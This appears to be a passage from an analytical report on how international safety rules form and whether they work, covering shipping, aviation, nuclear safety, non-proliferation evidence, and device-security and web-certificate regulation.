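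In its report for 2025, the Paris MoU says that its members increasingly encounter ships operating "outside legitimate oversight". These ships may be in poor condition and pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so inspectors cannot detain them and their faults do not count against their flags. The MoU's flag lists changed little in 2025, but they cover only inspected ships.

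The Paris MoU also reports a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates. When a genuine registry removes a ship, the owner can buy papers from a fake one, sometimes little more than a website that claims to act for a government. In December 2025 the United States seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela, and Guyana said the ship had been flying its flag without being registered there. A falsely flagged ship has no flag state to survey it or punish its owner. If it spills oil, its insurance may also be worthless, leaving the coastal state to pay for the clean-up.

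The regional inspection bodies shared more information with one another in 2025, which helps them recognise forged papers when a ship comes into port. To stop a ship at sea, governments need patrol boats or warships. On the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, but is unclear about what may happen next. Estonia detained one tanker without a valid flag, the *Kiwala*, in April 2025. A month later, its navy tried to stop another, the *Jaguar*. Russia sent a fighter jet, which briefly entered Estonian airspace, and the tanker sailed on towards Russia.

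## When accidents produced binding rules and when they did not

Some accidents have led to binding rules, though at very different speeds. IMO's safety management code followed two ferry disasters, double-hull requirements followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the Avianca crash helped prompt American ratings of foreign aviation regulators. These cases support the popular claim that disasters create mandates, but after the Fukushima disaster governments twice turned down a binding rule on reactor safety.

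### From the *Titanic* to flight MH370

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half the people on board. Delegates from 13 countries met in London the following year and agreed the first SOLAS convention on 20 January 1914. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, it required lifeboats and lifejackets for everyone, regular inspections, radio equipment and an international ice patrol. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified it. Britain, already at war, ratified it in December 1914 and reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended. The convention never entered into force, which IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements* attributes to the war.

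Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries wrote extensive regulations to apply the 1914 rules anyway, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. A conference of eighteen countries agreed on a replacement in 1929, which took effect in 1933.

Chernobyl produced both fast and slow results. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and in September governments adopted two conventions. One requires a state to warn others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other arranges emergency help. Neither covers how to run a reactor. The German lawyer Pelzer (2011), in *Does the Fukushima Nuclear Incident Require a Revision of the International Legal…*, recalls that the negotiations took only four weeks. Negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and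 1985, after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States.

Governments took eight years to adopt a treaty that did deal with reactors, the Convention on Nuclear Safety of June 1994. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, 17 of them from states with at least one reactor that had started up, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). Pelzer thinks states agreed to it only because it was "soft". The parties accept general duties on matters such as siting, design and independent regulation. Every three years they report to a meeting where the other parties question them, but no court or inspector enforces the duties.

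Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. In November 2015 the ICAO Council adopted a Standard requiring airlines to track large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans where air traffic controllers receive positions less often than that. MH370's transponder and automatic reports had stopped within an hour of take-off, so this tracking alone might not have located it. A second Standard therefore requires new large aircraft in distress to transmit their position automatically at least once a minute. The Council could adopt both Standards without waiting for ratifications, but it postponed the second to give the industry more time.

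| Accident | Rule | Adopted | In force | Time from accident to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Titanic*, April 1912** | First SOLAS convention | January 1914 | Never | None |
| | Second SOLAS convention | 1929 | 1933 | About 21 years |
| **Chernobyl, April 1986** | Convention on early notification | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| | Convention on assistance | September 1986 | February 1987 | 10 months |
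| | Convention on Nuclear Safety | June 1994 | October 1996 | 10½ years |
| **Fukushima, March 2011** | Compulsory IAEA safety reviews | Never | Never | None |
| | Amendment on existing reactors | Never | Never | None |
| **MH370, March 2014** | Tracking every 15 minutes | November 2015 | November 2018 | 4 years 8 months |
| | Automatic distress tracking | March 2016 | January 2025 | Nearly 11 years |

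The three Chernobyl treaties followed the same accident, so its size cannot explain why one took ten years longer than the others. The two faster treaties were based on existing drafts and required little of governments until an accident occurred.

Most histories of safety rules start with a rule and look back for the accident behind it, which makes accidents seem to lead to rules more often than they do. In December 1987, nine months after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, the Philippine ferry *Doña Paz* collided with a tanker and more than 4,000 people died. No comparable treaty rule followed. SOLAS covers international voyages, and the *Doña Paz* was on a domestic one. IMO did not adopt model regulations for domestic ferries until 2022, and they are not binding. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators recommended studying compulsory position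 reports, but ICAO did not adopt its tracking Standard until after MH370 disappeared.

Some important rules, including tacit acceptance and ICAO's compulsory audits, did not result from a single disaster. To test fairly whether accidents lead to binding rules, a researcher would start with every accident above some threshold of deaths or damage, count how many led to such rules, and compare that with how often governments adopt them without such an accident.

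### How the Fukushima plan became voluntary

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, Hibbs (2015) notes that Japan had stated in its 2010 report to the other parties that it "has ensured implementation" of the treaty. Hibbs thinks Japan had fallen short on the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants. The IAEA's detailed safety standards were only recommendations, and its experts reviewed a plant only if the government invited them.

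Russia was among the first to ask for stricter rules. It wanted to make IAEA standards compulsory and restrict building in earthquake zones, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin to Push Nuke Rules at G8* (2011). Its state nuclear company, Rosatom, was building 14 of the 62 reactors under construction worldwide, and critics suspected that Russia wanted to protect this business from public fear. At an IAEA ministerial conference in June 2011, Rosatom's head proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to match the IAEA's standards (Kirienko, 2011, *Statement by the Director-General, State Atomic Energy Corporation "Rosatom"*).

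Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, proposed a different kind of compulsion in his published speech to the conference. National regulators would first check every plant against earthquakes, floods and other extreme hazards. The IAEA would then send its own experts to one in ten plants, chosen at random, over about three years. Governments would agree in advance to a review of any of their plants, so no treaty would have to be amended. All member states could read the reports, and experts would return to check whether each plant had followed their advice.

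With 440 reactors in operation, this meant reviewing about 44 in three years, or 15 a year. If the IAEA drew a fresh sample each time, any one reactor would have a 10 percent chance of selection in each round. Its chance of at least one review in thirty years would be:

**1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65 percent**

Amano expected the uncertainty to give every operator a reason to improve, including those that the IAEA never visited.

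His proposals had "broad support" at the conference, according to the agency's own report, IAEA (2011). Some participants wanted to go further and make the reviews mandatory for every country that ran or was building a nuclear power plant, with public results. But the IAEA then had to turn the proposals into an action plan that all its members would accept. It sent governments a draft on 11 August and revised it after consulting them. Eco-Business' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* describes the changes:

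| | Earlier proposals and drafts | Draft of 29 August 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | 10 percent of the world's reactors in three years | None |
| **Choice of plants** | Possibly random | By invitation |
| **Regular reviews** | Countries would "commit to periodically invite" them | Countries are "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them |
| **Review of operational safety** | At least one in each nuclear country within three years | The same, with the word "voluntarily" added |

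The IAEA's board adopted the post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan by consensus on 13 September, and the full membership endorsed it nine days later. Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* reports that Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were disappointed. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* also lists Australia and New Zealand as critics, and quotes Canada's warning that people would see the plan as "a timid response".

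Eco-Business names the United States, India, China and Pakistan as opponents of compulsory outside inspections. A diplomat quoted in Claims Journal listed Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina as the chief opponents of giving the IAEA more authority, and said the United States was comfortable with the weaker text. Russia's position was less contradictory than it looks, because a government can favour a duty to meet international standards and still want its own regulator to judge compliance.

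The main objection was sovereignty. Steven Chu, the US energy secretary, said that national regulators and plant operators must keep "the central role". The Indian Department of Atomic Energy's *Chairman AEC Leader of Indian Delegation's Statement at IAEA General Conference* (2011) calls nuclear safety "a national responsibility". A senior diplomat from a developing country told The Moscow Times that "nobody would like to be subject to verification of compliance", not even governments that argued for compulsory rules. Time also helped the opponents. Less than six months after the accident, a Western diplomat told Reuters that governments were becoming less willing to act as thoughts of Fukushima faded.

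A better argument against compulsory reviews was that more reviews of the same kind might not have prevented the Fukushima disaster. The IAEA and others had reviewed the site several times before the accident, yet its emergency plan proved completely inadequate, according to Matthew Bunn, a nuclear safety specialist at Harvard. Pelzer wanted proof that a stricter treaty would work better, and that states would accept it, before anyone reopened the Convention on Nuclear Safety. He warned that a failed attempt would weaken the existing rules.

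### Switzerland's amendment

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding two sentences to Article 18 of the convention. The first would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releasing material that caused "long-term off-site contamination". The second would have applied these aims to existing plants, in order to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements". World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* reports that an earlier Swiss idea, to stop construction of older "Generation II" designs, had not survived the first discussions.

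In April 2014 two thirds of voting parties agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the amendment. Few governments objected to the rule for new plants, but the sentence on existing plants threatened countries with old reactors. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. European regulators had long made owners upgrade their plants continually. The United States relied on cheaper measures that its industry and regulators considered effective, and American experts acknowledged that compulsory major upgrades might force many plants to close.

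Hibbs reports that reactor manufacturers lobbied their governments to make sure the new requirements would not favour a competitor's design. The American AP1000, for example, is designed to hold a molten core inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR has a "core catcher" outside it.

The United States, Russia and Canada opposed the amendment, although Canada had wanted stronger outside reviews in 2011. Dahl reported in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that a senior US official compared the amendment to putting "a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen". The official predicted that the dispute would divide the parties and distract them from real problems.

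Opponents also had a serious procedural objection. The convention has no tacit acceptance, so an amendment needed a two-thirds vote for adoption and then ratification by three quarters of the parties, or 58 of the 77. Even then it would bind only those that had ratified it. Hibbs points to a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, which was still not in force ten years later. It took effect in May 2016. American officials told Nasralla (2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*) that ratification would have distracted governments from getting every party to participate fully in the existing reviews.

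The conference chair, Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, feared a "two speed" regime in which some parties had accepted the new duty and others had not. Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, came to a similar view. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he explains that countries without reactors and countries that already had such rules would have supported the amendment. But without the United States, China and India, it would have left out a large share of the world's reactors, so winning a vote would have changed little.

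This argument was partly circular, because some of the governments warning about incomplete ratification could have helped by ratifying. A treaty system can also survive with two levels of duty, as nuclear safeguards have since the first Additional Protocols. Still, Wanner was probably right about the practical effect. Fukushima led to a binding international rule only within Europe, where the EU adopted a directive on upgrading old reactors in July 2014. The amendment would therefore mostly have bound countries that already had the duty.

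### What the Vienna Declaration has changed

On 9 February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus instead of voting on Switzerland's proposed amendment. The declaration, printed in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), sets out principles to guide the parties "as appropriate". New plants should meet aims similar to those in the Swiss proposal. Governments should have existing plants assessed regularly and ensure that "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements are made in good time. National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account. Wanner thought parts of the declaration were more specific than his own country's proposal, but it is not legally binding.

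The clearest change since then is in what governments report. The parties agreed to cover the principles in their national reports from the next review meeting, in 2017, and to question one another about them. Governments can treat such a commitment almost as a duty. For example, Canada's regulator, the CNSC, writes in *Convention on Nuclear Safety* that its 2026 presentation showed how the country had fulfilled "the obligations of the Vienna Declaration".

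It is harder to show that the declaration has made any reactor safer. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), the parties agreed at their April 2026 meeting that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles. But the parties were judging themselves, and national regulators had begun ordering improvements soon after Fukushima, years before the declaration.

Participation in the reviews is also uneven. Of the convention's 98 parties, 13 submitted no report for the 2026 meeting and 11 more, including China, submitted one late. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less. Parties asked 5,481 written questions before the meeting and left only 79 unanswered. But the declaration does not require a party to act on criticism, even if it hears the same criticism at every meeting.

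### Why aviation accepted compulsory reviews

Delegates at the June 2011 conference had a paper from ICAO explaining how it had successfully turned its voluntary assessments into mandatory audits in 1999. Amano's proposal was similar in that it built on existing IAEA reviews and relied on states' advance consent instead of a new treaty. It was more modest than ICAO's programme because it would cover only a sample of plants, but more intrusive because it would send experts into them, whereas ICAO's auditors examine regulators.

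The IAEA had been reviewing nuclear plants since the early 1980s, far longer than ICAO's voluntary phase lasted, so a lack of voluntary experience does not explain the different results. But the two records provided different kinds of evidence. ICAO's assessments had found weak supervision, which was an argument for visiting every state, whereas Fukushima showed that a plant could be reviewed several times and still be unprepared.

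National control of energy probably mattered more. A reactor stays in one country and usually supplies that country's grid, and some governments link nuclear technology closely with defence. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons, and none has had to open all its civilian plants to IAEA safeguards inspectors. Most of the governments that wanted compulsory safety reviews had accepted such inspectors decades earlier. Concerns about energy and defence did not always lead to opposition, however. France has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on nuclear power, but in September 2011 President Nicolas Sarkozy called at the United Nations for mandatory safety inspections.

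Aviation regulators also risked a poor American rating, even if their government refused an ICAO audit. Nuclear regulators had no equivalent reason to accept the IAEA's reviews, because a country can keep running a reactor without foreign approval. Buyers of imported electricity could in principle demand a review, but most reactors serve domestic customers.

The United States had different interests in the two cases. In aviation, it wanted better supervision of foreign aircraft that landed at its airports, and expected its own regulator to meet the standard. In nuclear safety, it had the world's largest reactor fleet, with many old reactors, and would have paid much of the cost of compulsory upgrades. Both organisations sought consensus, which gave the largest states great influence over the result. Market penalties and American support are the most convincing explanations for aviation's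 success, but they are hard to separate because the United States provided both.

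## What the binding rules achieved: the evidence

Governments accepted compulsory audits in aviation and refused compulsory reviews of nuclear plants, but the difference matters for safety only if making such checks compulsory prevents accidents. Accident totals alone cannot show whether it does, because a rule that took effect while losses were already falling would look successful even if it did nothing. *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023) cites industry figures showing that the world lost 132 ships in 2012 and 58 in 2020. The company that compiled the figures attributes the decline to better construction, digital systems, tighter supervision and an improved safety culture.

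States also choose which treaties to join, and they tend to join those they already intended to obey. Good compliance among members may therefore reflect which states join rather than any effect of membership.

### Why good compliance may mean little

By the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states obey most treaties with very little enforcement. They thought most breaches came from vague wording or weak administration, and that help and openness worked better than punishment.

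In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually comply with treaties, but not that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with far fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes at concerts than others, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. High compliance may likewise reflect undemanding treaties, since governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

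The board member failed to measure difficulty. Downs and his co-authors call a treaty's difficulty its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to keep both to a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot keep them to a cut of more than about 37 percent.

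Tanker owners who wanted to trade with the United States had to build double hulls whatever IMO decided, so their compliance with MARPOL's 1992 double-hull amendment is weak evidence that MARPOL changed what they built.

This argument, however, concerns treaties that ask states to give up something they would like to keep doing, such as charging tariffs or polluting. Pilots over the high seas have no wish to break the right-of-way rules, because doing so endangers their own aircraft, yet the rules can still prevent collisions. Weak administration also causes failure in aviation, where ICAO's auditors found governments without the staff or laws to supervise an airline. Downs and colleagues admit that their measure is crude, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty.

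### A treaty that countries signed after they had complied

A treaty "constrains" states if it makes them behave differently, and "screens" them if it only separates those that would have complied anyway from the rest. The best-known attempt to distinguish the two effects comes from finance. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Countries that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. Her data are yearly observations of up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997.

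| Group | Share restricting payments |
|---|---|
| **Countries that had not signed** | 76% (1,326 of 1,746 observations) |
| **Countries that had signed** | 26% (350 of 1,354 observations) |
| **Future signatories, about four years before signing** | 70% |
| **Future signatories, just before signing** | 31% |

The last two rows show that most of the fall in restrictions came before countries signed. The IMF generally urged a country to accept Article VIII only once it had lifted most or all of its restrictions, so the 50-percentage-point gap between signatories and other countries in the first two rows overstates the effect of signing.

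But part of the fall from 70 to 31 percent may be an effect of the treaty, if governments lifted their restrictions because they planned to sign and wanted to be sure they could keep the promise. An analyst who subtracts the whole fall would then underestimate what the treaty did. Von Stein doubts this explanation because future signatories restricted payments less than other countries long before they signed. Some signatories also began restricting payments again about two years after signing, which is odd behaviour for governments protecting a reputation.

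An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for economic conditions and found that signing the treaty made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also tried to account for motives that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She estimated a reduction of about 13 points and concluded that the treaty itself had little effect.

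Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Only a government that expects to comply will sign, but a later crisis may tempt it to break its promise, and having made the promise then gives it a reason to comply. They also showed that much of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other modelling choices, such as how the model handled time.

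For their own estimate, they matched signatories with similar non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points. They could match only 42 to 47 of the 66 signings. In one typical matched sample, the rate of restrictions had fallen only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent before signing, so these countries may not represent the many that reformed before they signed. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences between signatories and non-signatories.

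### Accidents before and after the safety management code

The ISM Code presents the same difficulty, because shipping companies had several years to prepare before it became compulsory. *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution* (Knapp and Franses, 2009) analysed 50,367 shipping casualties (accidents to ships, whether or not anyone was hurt) from 1977 to 2007. It related monthly casualties per ship to the dates on which rules took effect, allowing for ships' age and size, port inspections and the state of the shipping market.

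The table converts their estimates for the code into percentages. Each compares a period with the time before governments adopted the code.

| Type of casualty | Between adoption and entry into force | After entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| **Very serious** | 16% fewer | 21% fewer |
| **Serious** | 19% fewer | 21% fewer |
| **Less serious** | 5% fewer, which could be chance | 30% fewer |

Most of the fall in more serious accidents came before the code became binding, and the further fall afterwards is too small to distinguish from chance. Companies may have improved early because they knew the code would soon bind them, and shipping may also have been getting safer for other reasons. Only the trend in less serious accidents fits the simple explanation that the legal duty reduced them.

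The results by ship type also fit that account poorly. Casualties fell mainly among dry bulk carriers and general cargo ships. Knapp and Franses found no such fall among passenger ships, although ferry disasters had prompted the code. The code's first stage took effect on 1 July 1998, the same day as new rules on lifeboats and fire tests, so their effects are hard to separate. Across all the conventions Knapp and Franses studied, entry into force had mixed immediate effects, though safety tended to improve as more states ratified them.

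Smaller studies of the code have mixed results. *Human Element and Accidents in Greek Shipping* reports a 12.2 percent reduction in accidents with human causes on Greek-flagged ships, using data from 1993 to 2006. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, reports that accidents involving human error seemed to be rising despite the code. Neither result includes a comparison with similar ships that the code didn't cover.

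Mok and colleagues compared Korean merchant ships with Korean fishing boats, which the code does not cover, and with merchant ships worldwide. They used Korean records from 1989 to 2020, divided into four eight-year periods. The Korean merchant fleet's accident record did not improve over that time, whereas serious casualties in the world fleet kept falling. An earlier Korean study that they review found a 12.1 percent fall in accidents among ships covered by the code, but it followed them for only seven years.

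Fishing boats are a poor comparison for merchant ships because they do different work and face different dangers. But they sail in the same waters and weather, so the comparison is better than none. The worldwide figures cover only 24 of the 32 years, so they are weaker evidence about the period before the code.

One reason for the disappointing results may be that companies comply only on paper. In a 2002 survey of Korean seafarers that Mok and colleagues cite, 97 percent said the code had increased their workload, but only 24 percent knew much about it.

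### What port inspections change

Following the same ship from one port inspection to the next is easier than comparing whole fleets. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) did this in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, using 4,080 observations from the Swedish maritime authority for 1996 to 2001. Among 874 repeat inspections, they found that the number of reported faults was 63 percent lower than at the previous inspection.

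Part of that fall is probably luck. Suppose inspectors usually find about three faults on a ship, but one inspector comes on a bad day and finds eight. The next inspector will probably find fewer, even if the owner does only normal upkeep. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

*Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) examined 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009. Ships with faults usually had fewer at the next inspection, but about half of the bulk carriers with a clean inspection had faults the next time. Since ships' records can also worsen between inspections, some of the improvements may not be due to the inspections.

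Some faults also persisted. A ship with a fault in its safety or fire equipment was about 17 percentage points more likely than other ships to have one at its next inspection, after allowing for age and type. Problems with certificates were less persistent, perhaps because a missing document costs less to replace than a corroded hull.

Fewer faults should mean fewer accidents, but that needs separate evidence. *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections over six years with three sets of casualty records. Inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of a very serious casualty, but not on that of a serious or less serious one.

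Inspectors deliberately choose risky ships, which can hide the benefit of inspections. For example, a fleet might have 1,000 risky ships, each with a 10 percent chance of an accident in a year, and 1,000 well-run ships, each with a 2 percent chance. An inspection might cut any ship's chance by a quarter, and inspectors might visit 800 of the risky ships and 200 of the well-run ones.

| Expected accidents | Inspected | Not inspected |
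|---|---|---|
| **Risky ships** | 60 among 800 (7.5%) | 20 among 200 (10%) |
| **Well-run ships** | 3 among 200 (1.5%) | 16 among 800 (2%) |
| **All ships** | 63 among 1,000 (6.3%) | 36 among 1,000 (3.6%) |

Inspection helps both kinds of ship, yet in the bottom row inspected ships seem nearly twice as likely to have accidents because of it. A researcher who can separate the risky ships from the others will see the benefit, but some of what inspectors notice is never recorded in a database. Mejia and colleagues add that casualty records are poor and that nobody can identify the accidents an inspection prevented.

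### Oversight scores and rare accidents

If countries with higher ICAO audit scores had fewer accidents, that would not show how much of the difference came from supervision, let alone how much came from making the audits compulsory. Richer countries can afford more inspectors, but they can also afford newer aircraft, better airports and more training.

Accidents are also too rare to judge most countries individually. Suppose a country's airlines make 100,000 flights a year and have two accidents per million flights. They should expect two accidents in ten years. If better supervision halved the risk, they should expect one. Assuming that accidents occur independently, the chance of none at all in ten years is:

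- **Before the improvement:** e⁻² = 0.14, or 14 percent
- **After the improvement:** e⁻¹ = 0.37, or 37 percent

A single crash or a decade without an accident is therefore only weak evidence about whether the regulator has improved. Researchers have to pool data from many countries, which reintroduces the differences in wealth and equipment.

ICAO set out to audit every member once audits became compulsory, which left few unaudited states to compare with the audited ones. The voluntary assessments of 1996 to 1998 did leave a group of unassessed states, but those states had chosen to stay out. A better test would use the order of ICAO's visits after 1999 to compare accidents in countries audited early with accidents in countries still waiting, provided ICAO did not choose the early countries for their safety records.

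Severe reactor accidents are even rarer. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are far too few to test statistically whether the Convention on Nuclear Safety has made reactors safer.

### Has the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped weapons programmes?

No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Supporters of the treaty can cite this record, but most countries have never tried to build a bomb and had little reason to refuse a treaty that forbade it.

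Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 such studies in 2016. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Their own study used matching to try to correct for selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members. The difference is 5.5 percentage points, or a reduction of about five sixths.

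This is much better evidence than a simple count of members, but CSIS raises three problems. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intention, so two countries that look alike may have had different intentions when one of them joined. Historians disagree about which countries had weapons programmes and when these began and ended. There have been so few programmes that reclassifying a handful can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. That makes a real effect more likely, but intentions may still explain part of the finding.

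The effect may also depend on whether a country already has a nuclear programme when it encounters the rules. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative treats proliferation as a series of stages that a country can enter or leave. It found that the non-proliferation regime discouraged countries without a nuclear programme from seeking weapons, but made countries that already had one less likely to turn back. An average across all countries would combine these opposite effects.

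Even a reliable estimate of the whole treaty's effect would not show how much each part contributed. Members admit inspectors, gain easier access to civilian technology and promise not to build weapons. Many also have allies who press them to stay non-nuclear. Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison cannot show how much of the reduction would have remained if inspection had stayed a condition set by sellers.

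### Does a voluntary stage help or delay?

None of these studies measures whether starting with a voluntary rule brings a binding one sooner. Experience with a recommended code can settle technical arguments and reveal problems, as ICAO's voluntary assessments did. But it can also reduce the pressure to act, because governments that oppose a binding rule can point to the code as proof that they have acted.

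The time a rule took to go from recommendation to mandate does not show which of these accounts is right. IMO took 38 years to make its dangerous goods code compulsory but only nine for the first stage of its safety management rules, which a fatal ferry fire had made more urgent. Governments may also choose a voluntary text when a binding one faces strong opposition, and such rules would take longer to become binding even if the voluntary stage had helped.

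A fair test would include every proposed rule, even those that governments rejected or left as advice, and follow each one from the time it was proposed. For the safety management code, that means starting with Britain's proposal of December 1987 rather than the voluntary guidelines of 1989. The researcher would then compare proposals that faced similar opposition but took different routes. Even so, nobody can know whether the governments that turned Britain down in 1988 would have agreed sooner if they had not had guidelines to offer instead.

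## Digital infrastructure: device security, web certificates and internet routing

No organisation like ICAO or IMO sets binding security rules for the internet. Rules have still spread, and some went from voluntary to binding within a few years. National and European Union law now covers the security of connected devices. Browser companies decide which web certificates to trust, and network operators mostly decide for themselves how to protect internet traffic routes.

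### One password rule, from advice to law

Many connected devices used to ship with a default password, such as "admin", that was the same on every unit. Anyone who found it in one manual could log in to all of them. In 2016 attackers used lists of such passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers. They used this network, known as Mirai, to flood internet services with traffic.

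The consumer group Which? later tested a home full of smart devices. In one week, attackers made 2,684 attempts to guess default passwords on five of them, according to Lewis Silkin's *No more password1s allowed* (2024). At that rate, about 540 guesses per device a week, an attacker would need about 100 million years to try every eight-character password made of lower-case letters and digits, but may guess a universal default on the first try.

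In 2018 the UK government's *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* set out thirteen voluntary guidelines and prioritised the first three, on default passwords, reports of security flaws, and software updates. According to Mondaq's *UK government releases IoT security code of practice*, the first says that every device should have a unique password that cannot be reset to a universal factory default. Manufacturers could do this cheaply. A commentary from the same year, *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*, said the code contained "nothing truly ground-breaking".

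ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. The standard uses "shall" for its main provisions, but a manufacturer can lawfully ignore it unless some other rule requires compliance.

By then the UK government was preparing to legislate. It had begun consulting on compulsory rules in May 2019, less than seven months after publishing the code, so it had little time to learn from voluntary use. The binding rules took effect on 29 April 2024. According to The Hacker News' *Default Passwords* (2024), they require manufacturers to avoid guessable default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long a device will receive security updates. Ten of the code's thirteen guidelines stayed voluntary. The one on updates became weaker, because the code had asked manufacturers to keep software updated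 and the law only makes them tell buyers how long they will do so.

A manufacturer that meets the relevant parts of EN 303 645 counts as complying with the British password rule. Most smart devices sold in Britain come from abroad, but the law also binds importers and retailers. Vumetric's *UK enacts IoT cybersecurity law* (2024) gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue.

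The EU took a more general approach. Since August 2025, its radio-equipment rules have required wireless devices that connect to the internet to protect networks, personal data and payments. The rules leave password requirements to supporting technical standards. When the European Commission recognised those standards, it specified that a manufacturer that lets users go without a password cannot rely on the standards alone to prove compliance.

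| Stage | Requirement on passwords | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| **UK code, 2018** | Unique to each device, with no reset to a universal default | Voluntary |
| **EN 303 645, 2020** | Unique to each device or chosen by the user, once the device is out of its factory state | Voluntary |
| **UK regulations, April 2024** | Unique to each product or chosen by the user; unique ones must not be easy to guess | National law |
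| **EU radio-equipment rules, August 2025** | General duties, with the detail in supporting standards | EU law |
| **EU Cyber Resilience Act, December 2027** | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access | EU law |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as hardware, and its essential requirements do not mention passwords. The password rule therefore became less precise when it became binding in EU law, and manufacturers will again depend on technical standards for the detail.

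The act entered into force on 10 December 2024 but applies in stages. Rules on the bodies that assess products came first, on 11 June 2026. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They must send the first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including a conformity assessment and ten years of record-keeping, apply from 11 December 2027 (Matheson, *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

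Products on sale before that date are generally exempt from the design requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting duty has no such exemption and continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. IMO's double-hull rules gave existing tankers similar relief from new design requirements.

### How browsers govern web certificates

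A web certificate lets a browser check that it has reached a real website and not an impostor. The process has four steps:

1. A bank, for example, creates a pair of linked keys, one public and one secret.
2. A certificate issuer checks that the applicant controls the bank's web address, then signs a file linking that address to the public key.
3. When a customer connects, the bank's server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the secret key.
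4. The browser checks the signature against its list of trusted issuers, called a root store. If the issuer is not on the list, the customer sees a warning.

Almost any trusted issuer can vouch for almost any address, so one careless issuer puts every website at risk.

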